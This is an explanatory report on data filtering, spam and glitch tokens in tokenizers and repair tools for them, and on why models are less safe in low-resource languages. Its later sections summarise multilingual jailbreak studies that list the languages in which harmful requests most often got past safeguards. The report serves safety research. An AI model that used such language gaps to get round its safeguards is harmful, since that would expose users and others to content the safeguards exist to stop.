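Developers disagree about how much text to discard. The best evidence for strict filtering comes from tests with a fixed amount of training, where selecting better text usually gives a better model. But the best share to keep differs by language. Turki and colleagues varied this share using the same multilingual classifier and trained a model on 103 billion tokens each time.

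| Language | Share of text kept | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 40.6% |
| French | 15% | 42.1% |
| Spanish | 10% | 38.6% |
| Spanish | 15% | 39.0% |
| Arabic | 10%, repeated 10 times | 37.0% |
| Arabic | 20%, repeated 5 times | 37.1% |
| Arabic | 56% | 37.6% |

Arabic has less text, so the text left after strict filtering had to be repeated many times to fill the training run. The model did worse than with a loose filter. The difference was small, about half a point, but random variation in Arabic was only about 0.3 points. A language with much less text than Arabic would need even more repeats.

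Oepen and colleagues found less benefit from strict filtering. They trained Spanish models on 100 billion tokens of HPLT 3.0, chosen at random, from the top of a quality ranking or from the bottom. Text from the bottom gave clearly worse results, but text from the top was not clearly better than random text, perhaps because it was less varied. Results for French were similar. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It argues that quality classifiers help by discarding bad text, not by selecting text similar to the good examples. If so, a mild filter that removes only clear junk should provide much of the benefit.

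Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and argue that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times. Small models did better with filtering, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted English test texts best after training on the unfiltered version.

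The larger models could learn even from shuffled text. Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words they had put in random order, and the model with 330 million parameters improved even with twice as much shuffled text as normal text. But the improvement disappeared when the model had to predict the first word of a document, because it had no context showing whether the text was shuffled. A model given only the word "insulin", as in the earlier example, has the same problem.

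For the largest languages, this result has little practical effect yet. The researchers estimate that on an archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text from a standard filter only with about 10^30 operations, or 2,000 times the computation they cite for the largest training runs. The crossover came much sooner with less text. In a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Basque has about 1.5 billion tokens in FineWeb2, so the case against strict filtering may be strongest for languages with little text.

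That inference is limited because all the test texts were in English. The raw text collected for a small language can be almost entirely in other languages, as with Gilaki, and a developer would still have to remove the text in those languages. The researchers also measured how well models predict good text, but did not check whether the models produced gambling phrases. A model could predict good text well and still continue a lottery name with an advertisement.

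The strongest argument for removing some text entirely is safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering selected harmful material out of pretraining data makes safeguards in open-weight models harder to undo. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so safeguards added in post-training are easy to attack. It should be harder to bring out knowledge that a model never acquired than knowledge that post-training only suppressed.

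This result is only indirectly relevant to spam. It supports the idea that leaving data out of pretraining can have a lasting effect, which might also apply to associations between gambling phrases. But a lottery slogan contains no dangerous knowledge, and ChatGPT has produced such slogans unprompted, without anyone retraining it. If a developer removes spam from the model's training text but not from the tokenizer's, the vocabulary can contain spam tokens that the model has rarely seen in training, so the developer would have to filter both.

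For a page like the one in mC4, the least wasteful solution may be to delete only the spam. The RefinedWeb pipeline filters whole documents, then individual lines. If the gambling phrases are on separate lines, a line filter could remove them and keep the article. This would help most in languages with few articles, but it would need rules or a classifier that recognises spam in each of those languages.

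## Can spam tokens be found and repaired in a finished model?

Anyone can find spam tokens by reading a published vocabulary, and newer tools can repair most of the tokens that a model misreads. The best of these repairs changes only the model's input. It would not have stopped OpenAI's models from writing gambling advertisements in 2026, because those conversations contained no spam phrases to repair.

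### Why the tokens outlast the spam

Cleaning the corpus after the vocabulary is built doesn't remove a spam token, because the tokenizer still uses the merge rules it learned from the older text. The model then trains on fewer examples of the token, which can turn it into a glitch token. Later models that reuse the tokenizer also keep the token, as OpenAI's have done since GPT-4o.

Deleting a glitch token's merge rule from a finished model's tokenizer can break normal tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on every glitch token in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. The deletions repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones, leaving both models with more faulty tokens than before. Normal tokens break because the tokenizer often builds them from glitch tokens. In Qwen's vocabulary, for example, the tokenizer can't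 build "Infrastructure" without the glitch token "rastructure".

### Three ways to search

A spam token is not always a glitch token. GPT-5, for example, translated some of the gambling phrases correctly every time. Developers have to test a model to find the tokens it mishandles, usually by asking it to repeat each one. This can take days for a large vocabulary, so researchers have looked for faster methods that use the model's weights, such as Land and Bartolo's.

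*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents GlitchHunter, a program that finds glitch tokens by using the fact that they tend to have similar embeddings. It links each token to the 50 tokens with the closest embeddings and divides this network into clusters. It then tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster by asking the model to repeat them, spell them and count their characters. It drops the clusters in which it finds no failures, regroups the remaining tokens and repeats this until no more clusters drop out. The program needs access to the embedding matrix and must be able to query the model. On eight open models, 99.4% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens, but it found only 63.2% of all the glitch tokens.

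*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found that glitch tokens produce unusual internal activations, especially in the layers near the output. The program prompts the model to repeat each token in a random tenth of the vocabulary, records the activations, and trains a classifier to tell the failures from the successes. It then applies the classifier to the rest of the vocabulary and retests every token that the classifier flags. This requires access to the activations while the model runs. The program found 64.5% of the glitch tokens in five open models. It reported no false positives, because its final check is the same test that defines a glitch token.

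GlitchHunter found only 26.5% in the same comparison. It did worst on the two models with the largest vocabularies, finding 14.4% for Qwen and 10.6% for Gemma, which suggests it might also do poorly on GPT-4o's vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. The entropy is 0.06 if the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. GlitchMiner uses the model's weights to calculate how a small change in a token's embedding would change the entropy, then uses the result to choose which nearby tokens to test next. On ten models from five families, it found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods. It may still miss tokens that the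 model misreads while giving one next token a high probability.

Outsiders can't run any of these tools on a closed model. The tools also use different criteria. In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32,000 tokens, Li, Liu and colleagues counted about 2,300 glitch tokens, Zhang, Meng and colleagues counted 6,425, and *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) counted 4,743. The teams used different prompts, and whether a model passes can depend on the wording. Many of the tokens that failed are ordinary pieces of words or code, so these counts don't measure how many tokens come from spam.

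A developer worried only about spam has few enough tokens to test them all without a shortcut. Zhang, Meng and colleagues took about 60 hours to test all 256,000 tokens of a small Gemma model, or 0.84 seconds per token. At that rate, testing the 773 polluted tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary would take about 11 minutes.

### How GlitchPatch splits a faulty token

GlitchPatch leaves the model and the tokenizer unchanged. It replaces a faulty token's ID with the IDs of smaller tokens that spell the same text. For example, it might replace the ID for 大发快三 with the IDs for its four characters.

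Splitting faulty tokens into smaller ones can work only if the model understands text that has been split in an unusual way. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks. When each prompt was split at random into smaller tokens than usual, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters reduced these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. GlitchPatch makes a much smaller change, because it splits only the faulty tokens.

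These three models had been through post-training. Models with only pretraining wrote nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear" after a prompt split into characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model understand such prompts but perceive misspellings in them, so a model with only pretraining continues in the same style, while a post-trained model writes a normal reply. GlitchPatch may therefore suit chat models better than models without post-training. It may also work better in some languages than others, since Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ghosh and Jyothi whose title states that models' robustness to unusual splits varies by language.

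The program builds its table of replacements before anyone uses the model:

1. It asks the model to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in the vocabulary. A token that fails any of these tests counts as a glitch token.
2. For each glitch token, it looks for ways to spell the same text with tokens that passed all three tests. A replacement can add at most eight tokens.
3. It ranks the possible splits by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail some extra tests. It keeps the best eight.
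4. It tries these splits in complete prompts. A split must pass three check tests, and 12 further prompts then give it a score.
5. It tests the split with the highest score on four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, the program keeps the original token.

The score in step 4 is

U = fixed ÷ 12 − 2 × broken ÷ passed − 0.02 × added ÷ 8

where "passed" is the number of the 12 prompts that the model handled correctly with the original token, "fixed" and "broken" are the numbers that the new split repairs and spoils, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model passed 4 prompts with the original token. A split that adds 3 tokens, fixes 6 prompts and breaks 1 scores 6/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 3/8 = −0.0075. The program rejects it, because the score must exceed 0.05. If the split broke nothing, it would score 0.49 and go on to step 5.

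When someone uses the model, the tokenizer works as usual, and the software then looks up each token number in the table and makes any replacements.

### How well it works

Tang and colleagues tested ten open models: two from the Llama 3.1 series, two from Gemma 4, three recent Qwen models, Mistral-7B, GLM-4.7-Flash and DeepSeek-VL2. GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.1% of the glitch tokens (range 80.5% to 91.0%). The share of faulty tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.9% to 2.3%.

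The search for a good split matters. In three of the models, replacing each glitch token with the two pieces the tokenizer had merged to form it repaired only 38–44% of them. Splitting the tokens into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%, even without a limit on length.

No normal token stopped working, but this was guaranteed because the table contains only glitch tokens. A better test of side effects is whether a model can still answer questions about the words around a replacement. Tang and colleagues asked three models 1,500 such questions, and GlitchPatch corrected six answers and made seven wrong. Scores on general tests hardly changed, but only 1.5% of the questions in those tests contained a token that GlitchPatch replaced. GlitchPatch added less than 0.1% to the time per request on average. Building the table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs, and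 a developer has to rebuild it whenever the model's weights change.

The repair rate is lower in realistic tasks. Five models had to answer questions about names that contained glitch tokens, copy whole sentences and complete computer code. GlitchPatch raised their average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. The models would not have scored 100% with normal tokens either, so glitch tokens do not cause all the remaining errors.

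The researchers don't report separate results for spam tokens, but long slogans should be among the easier ones to repair. In Qwen3.8-27B, GlitchPatch repaired 85% of the glitch tokens that had one to three possible splits and 99% of those with more than 50. It could not repair the 5% that cannot be split, which are mostly short. A slogan of eight characters usually contains several ordinary words, so there should be many ways to split it. The best evidence from an OpenAI model comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o used Chinese phrases far more reliably after their tokens were split into shorter words.

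Other repairs change the model's internals. GlitchProber can also adjust a glitch token's activations to resemble those of normal tokens. GlitchEdit, from Tang, Qi and colleagues' *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), blends the token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component that switches on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, GlitchProber repaired 24.6% of glitch tokens, GlitchEdit 58.4% and GlitchCleaner 70.7%.

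Fan and colleagues had reported 86.9% for GlitchCleaner in their own tests. They trained it on the same kind of prompt they used to identify glitch tokens, which may have raised that figure. Tang and colleagues also used stricter tests, and they had an interest in GlitchPatch performing better.

### Misreading and unprompted output

GlitchPatch changes the model's input, but the model can still generate any token. When a lottery slogan appears in a tool call, the prompt usually contains no slogan, so GlitchPatch has nothing to replace.

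| Remedy | Main cost | Misreading | Unprompted slogans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the vocabulary before training | Some labour, but only for a new model | Prevents it | Prevents single-token slogans |
| Split faulty tokens in the input | A new table for each version of the model | Repairs most of it | No effect |
| Block chosen tokens in the output | A reliable list of tokens | No effect | Stops the listed tokens |
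| Train on the neglected tokens | More training, with a risk of damage | Can repair it | Might reduce them |
| Replace the tokenizer | Extensive retraining or a new model | Can repair it | Removes single-token slogans |

Checking the vocabulary before training the model is the easiest fix. The 773 polluted tokens are less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's vocabulary, and a few readers could review its long Chinese tokens. The developer can then clean the tokenizer's training text and rebuild the vocabulary. Removing tokens before training doesn't cause the "Infrastructure" problem, because the model has not yet learned to depend on them. The developer should also count how often the remaining tokens appear in the final training corpus, as *Reversible Foundations* recommends, because a harmless token can still be under-trained.

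Blocking is the quickest way to stop the advertisements. The software that runs the model gives each token on a blocklist a probability of zero. The list would need to include partial slogans, because a model that can't write 大发快三 may still write 大发快. Blocking would not fix the broken tool call. If the marker that should start the call is still unavailable, the model will write some other wrong token instead. Blocking the stray Georgian and Armenian words as well would harm people who use these languages.

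More training can teach a model to read a neglected token, but it can also badly damage the model's other abilities. After Zhang, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 examples of repeating text, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing among four answers. Its success rate on programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Training on varied text that uses the tokens in context would probably do less harm. To reduce unprompted slogans, the training would also have to cover the places where they appear, such as the start of a tool call. Training on gambling pages would teach the model to read the phrases, but also to continue them with more gambling phrases.

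Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model takes the most work of any option, because the model learned language through the old tokens. The developer can keep the embeddings of tokens that are in both vocabularies, but has to train embeddings for the new tokens and let the rest of the model adapt. Changing the tokenizer is easier when training a new model from scratch. But OpenAI's spam tokens appeared in a new vocabulary, so a new tokenizer helps only if its training text is clean.

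None of these remedies removes associations a model has learned from whole pages. GPT-4-turbo could explain most of the spam phrases without having single tokens for them, so it must have learned about many of them through ordinary tokens. If a model has learned from gambling pages that one lottery name follows another, splitting the name into characters won't remove that association. Splitting may make the association easier to trigger, because the model can now process the name.

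## Are models less safe in languages whose training data hold more spam?

Models give harmful answers more often in some languages than in others, although the gap has narrowed since 2023. Spam is unlikely to be the main cause. The widest gaps are in languages with little text, such as Tajik and Hausa, whereas Chinese, the language with the best-documented spam, tends to score close to other large languages. Direct tests of models show the gaps, but the role of spam is inferred, because no known study measures both a model's exposure to spam and its safety.

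### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

The gap became widely known in 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach tested GPT-4. According to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), harmful requests in low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. A request counted if GPT-4 complied in any of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 315 harmful requests that native speakers had translated into nine languages. Low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The difference appeared even when the user was not trying to get around the safeguards. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models in ten languages and also found more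 unsafe answers outside English.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) report GPT-4's results for individual languages. They machine-translated harmful requests and classified the answers as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. Their harmful rate leaves out the irrelevant answers.

| Language | Harmful share of relevant answers | Relevant share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0% | 100% |
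| French | 0% | 100% |
| Russian | 2% | 99% |
| Urdu | 27% | 72% |
| Hausa | 32% | 76% |
| Igbo | 38% | 72% |

The rate was at most 2% in every high-resource language and at least 25% in every low-resource one. GPT-4 sorted the answers itself, from machine translations, so sorting errors could account for a difference of a few percentage points, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The strongest recent models do much better on the old tests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), mainly a study of security risks in Korean and English, reran Deng and colleagues' requests on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. In frontier models, the safety gap between low-resource languages and the rest had largely closed. Some of this progress may be specific to the test, since the requests had been public for more than two years.

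Tests with newly written requests still show modest gaps between languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, scoring each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 only because filters blocked every request before it reached the model. Of the other 12 models, seven scored lower across the four languages than in English alone, two scored the same and three scored slightly higher.

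Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall. Since English supplies a quarter of the overall score, the average for the other three languages must be about

(4 × 0.53 − 0.65) ÷ 3 = 0.49

which is 0.16 below English. All four languages have plenty of text, so these results don't show how the same models behave in Hausa or Tajik.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by national AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. The institutes and their partners tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, and published the results under the names Model A and Model B. On average, human annotators found 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. Results in every language were within about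 10–15% of the English result.

The models were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In each of Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On requests for private information, English was less safe than the best other language, scoring about 8% lower for Model A and 14% lower for Model B. Most languages had only one test run and a few annotators, so small differences between them are unreliable.

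Smaller open models have the widest recent gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but in the other languages it gave between five (6.7%, in Tagalog) and eight (10.7%, in Swahili and Bengali). The difference between English and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance, but the counts are too small to rank the other five languages.

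Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found much larger differences in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The table's resource classes run from 0, for languages with the least data, to 5.

| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% |
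| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% |

The order follows the amount of data, not the number of speakers. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million. The rates overstate the danger because they count any answer that isn't a refusal, even nonsense, as a failure. A separate measure put the rate of successful attacks at 16% for Belarusian.

### Rival explanations

Developers may do less safety training in small languages. *MPO* (2025) measured how strongly three models preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one in six languages. The preference was weaker in languages with fewer resources, and it partly tracked how safe the models were in each language. This helps locate the weakness but doesn't establish its cause, because poor understanding of a language could also weaken the preference.

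The separate models that screen requests and answers have a similar problem. One of them now covers 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the training data for such models is largely machine-translated English examples. In one test of hate-speech detection in Southeast Asian languages, accuracy was lowest in Tagalog.

Weak comprehension can make a model look more or less dangerous. A model that misunderstands a harmful request may fail to refuse it, but may also be unable to give a useful answer. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found both patterns among six models. Attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. For Aya 101, a multilingual model, the success rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. This was not a sign of better safeguards, because the model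 understood so little Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent, with differences of 7 points or less.

The institutes' joint test had the same difficulty with Telugu. Annotators marked many answers harmless because they were unrelated to the request, and one model answered in English more than 75% of the time.

Inefficient tokenization may also make models less safe in some languages. A tokenizer built mostly on large languages cuts the text of a small one into many short tokens, which makes requests longer and may make them harder for the model to interpret. None of these safety tests isolates the effect of tokenization. Zheng and colleagues found that some models handle unusual splits much better than others, but those models had been trained on the same text split in the normal way. They would have no such training in a language that the tokenizer always cuts up. Chinese spam tokens,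 by contrast, are too long.

Part of the measured gap may also come from the tests. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that open-ended tests can confuse unsafe answers with basic grammatical failures. AI judges are also less reliable outside English. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Its most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

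*ROK-FORTRESS* measured how closely AI judges agreed with people, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on English requests and 0.65 on the same requests translated into Korean.

The people who know a language best may have little say in how researchers test models in it. Kenya's institute annotated the Swahili answers in the joint test, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that the institute did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. In a later test of AI agents, the institutes used two AI judges instead of one and recorded more about the quality of each answer, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

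### Does the gap begin in pretraining?

Shen and colleagues tried to find when in training the gap arises. They took Meta's open model Llama 2, before any post-training, and trained it on examples of safe behaviour translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. One version learned from example answers. Another went on to reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers. They also tested Meta's own chat version. The table gives the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

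| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Trained on example answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Further trained with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |

The gap is small after pretraining because the model has not yet learned to refuse in any language. It grows during post-training, which works better in high-resource languages. The researchers used the same safety examples in all ten languages, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the model had seen too little text in the low-resource languages during pretraining to learn much from the examples. Their reward model's accuracy supports this. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only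 49.4% in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing.

Poor translation could produce the same pattern, since a model can't learn much from garbled examples in Hausa or Kamba. The researchers' test of their own explanation also supports it less than it appears to. They repeated the training on example answers with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that had received further pretraining in many languages. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the high-resource ones. Both rates fell by 2.4 points, so the extra pretraining improved safety slightly in both groups but left the gap between them unchanged.

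Research on models' internals better supports the idea that refusal depends on how well a model knows a language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in different languages, including Chinese, provided that they already refuse reliably in those languages. Ivanova found that Belarusian largely shares this mechanism with English, but that Bashkir and Tajik share it only weakly.

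She also measured how clearly the model separates harmful from harmless requests internally. Values near 0 mean that the two groups overlap. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yoruba 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046. A model that hardly distinguishes the two kinds of request in Tajik has little basis for refusing one and answering the other. These results come from a single model, but they suggest how safety training in English can protect speakers of Belarusian but largely fail speakers of Tajik.

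These studies concern the amount of text in a language, not its quality. Spam could still make models less safe in a language if it replaced text they would have learned the language from. This is most plausible where legitimate text is scarce, but the main problems in small corpora are text in the wrong language and poor translation.

### What Chinese shows

In Shen and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 0% in Chinese, against 32% in Hausa and 38% in Igbo, both low-resource languages. This would be evidence against spam as the main cause of the gaps if Hausa and Igbo text held little spam, but nobody has counted the spam in either language by a comparable method. Yoruba is better documented. Readers who inspected HPLT 3.0 found about as little unnatural text in Yoruba as in Chinese, yet Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse most harmful requests in Yoruba.

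In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) collected 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages and measured how toxic the output of more than 60 models was. Toxicity was higher in languages with fewer resources, which again points to scarcity, and in larger models. But a lottery advertisement contains no insults or threats, so a model could produce a lot of gambling spam and still score well on this test.

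The comparison with low-resource languages can't rule out a smaller effect. Suppose that a language with plenty of clean text has a harmful rate of 1%, that scarcity adds 29 points and that heavy spam adds 4. The rates would then be

Chinese: 1% + 4% = 5%

Hausa: 1% + 29% = 30%

and Chinese would look much safer even though spam had made it five times worse.

Comparing Chinese with other high-resource languages removes most of the effect of data scarcity. In GPT-4, the rate was 0% for Chinese and 0–2% for the other eight high-resource languages, so Chinese shows no sign of an extra 4 points. But GPT-4 is a poor model for this test. Its vocabulary, unlike GPT-4o's, has no Chinese spam tokens, and its training text may have contained less Chinese spam. It also refused nearly every request in the high-resource languages, so a difference between them would be hard to detect.

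The joint test used models that failed more often. On jailbreaks, 65% of the Mandarin answers from one model and 67% from the other were acceptable, compared with about 50% for Japanese, Korean and Swahili in at least one of the models. A shortage of text doesn't explain the poor results in Japanese and Korean, which both have plenty, and spam doesn't explain them well either, since Mandarin did better.

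Several other differences could hide an effect of spam in Chinese. Chinese companies have good reason to do safety training in their own language, which may be why Qwen does well in Chinese. Some filters also remove most of the spam in a raw crawl before a model trains on it. Most of these tests use requests translated from English. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) argues that translation can't produce the evasive wording that Chinese speakers use, which relies on the writing system, similar sounds and internet slang. A model may therefore seem safer in Chinese than it is.

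### Narrower harms

Spam has clearer effects on the reliability of answers. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain and translate 166 Chinese tokens, many of them gambling or pornographic phrases, and repeated each request five times. GPT-4 graded 51% of the explanations and 47% of the translations as correct, but about 70% as consistent. GPT-4o therefore often repeated the same wrong answer, so asking again would not always reveal the mistake. The researchers suggest that such errors could matter in fraud detection or legal review.

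The same misreading made GPT-4o look safer. For each token, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each wrote two sentences, and GPT-4 ranked the four by privacy and security. GPT-4o's sentence from the whole token ranked first 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the one it wrote after the researchers split the token into ordinary words. Yang and colleagues think that GPT-4o missed the meaning of the gambling and pornographic phrases and wrote about something harmless instead. A safety test that used such phrases could give the model a higher score for not understanding them.

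Models can also produce gambling or sexual phrases that nobody asked for, as ChatGPT and Codex did in Chinese during 2026. Standard safety tests are likely to miss this harm because they count harmful answers to harmful requests, but these advertisements appeared in conversation titles and tool calls. A comparison between languages would also miss much of it, because many of the people who saw the Chinese spam were working in English or Japanese.

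The AI Incident Database's *Incident 729*, based on a 2024 news report, lists weaker safeguards in GPT-4o as a possible effect of the spam tokens, not a measured one. Possible and actual harm are easily confused in such databases. The OECD's *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* collects four articles about Zhang and colleagues' research, all with essentially the same headline. Its AI-generated labels, which are not official OECD views, class three articles as hazards, meaning harm is plausible but has not occurred, and the fourth as an incident, meaning harm has occurred.

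### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues measured spam in vocabularies and tested whether models could repeat it, but did not test how the models answered harmful requests. The safety studies tested answers to harmful requests but did not measure spam. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications and found very little work that traces safety in different languages back to training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that earlier reviews did not bring together explanations of why safety training fails to carry over from one language to another.

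Researchers could test this directly with existing corpora. They could train one model on Chinese text from mC4 and OSCAR and another on the same amount from CulturaX, the cleaned combination of the two, with everything else the same, including post-training. They would then count harmful answers in Chinese and unprompted gambling phrases. Because CulturaX's cleaning removed other poor text as well as spam, a third model would need to be trained on the cleaned text with only the spam pages put back. A fourth, trained on a tenth as much clean Chinese text, would show whether having less text does more damage than spam.
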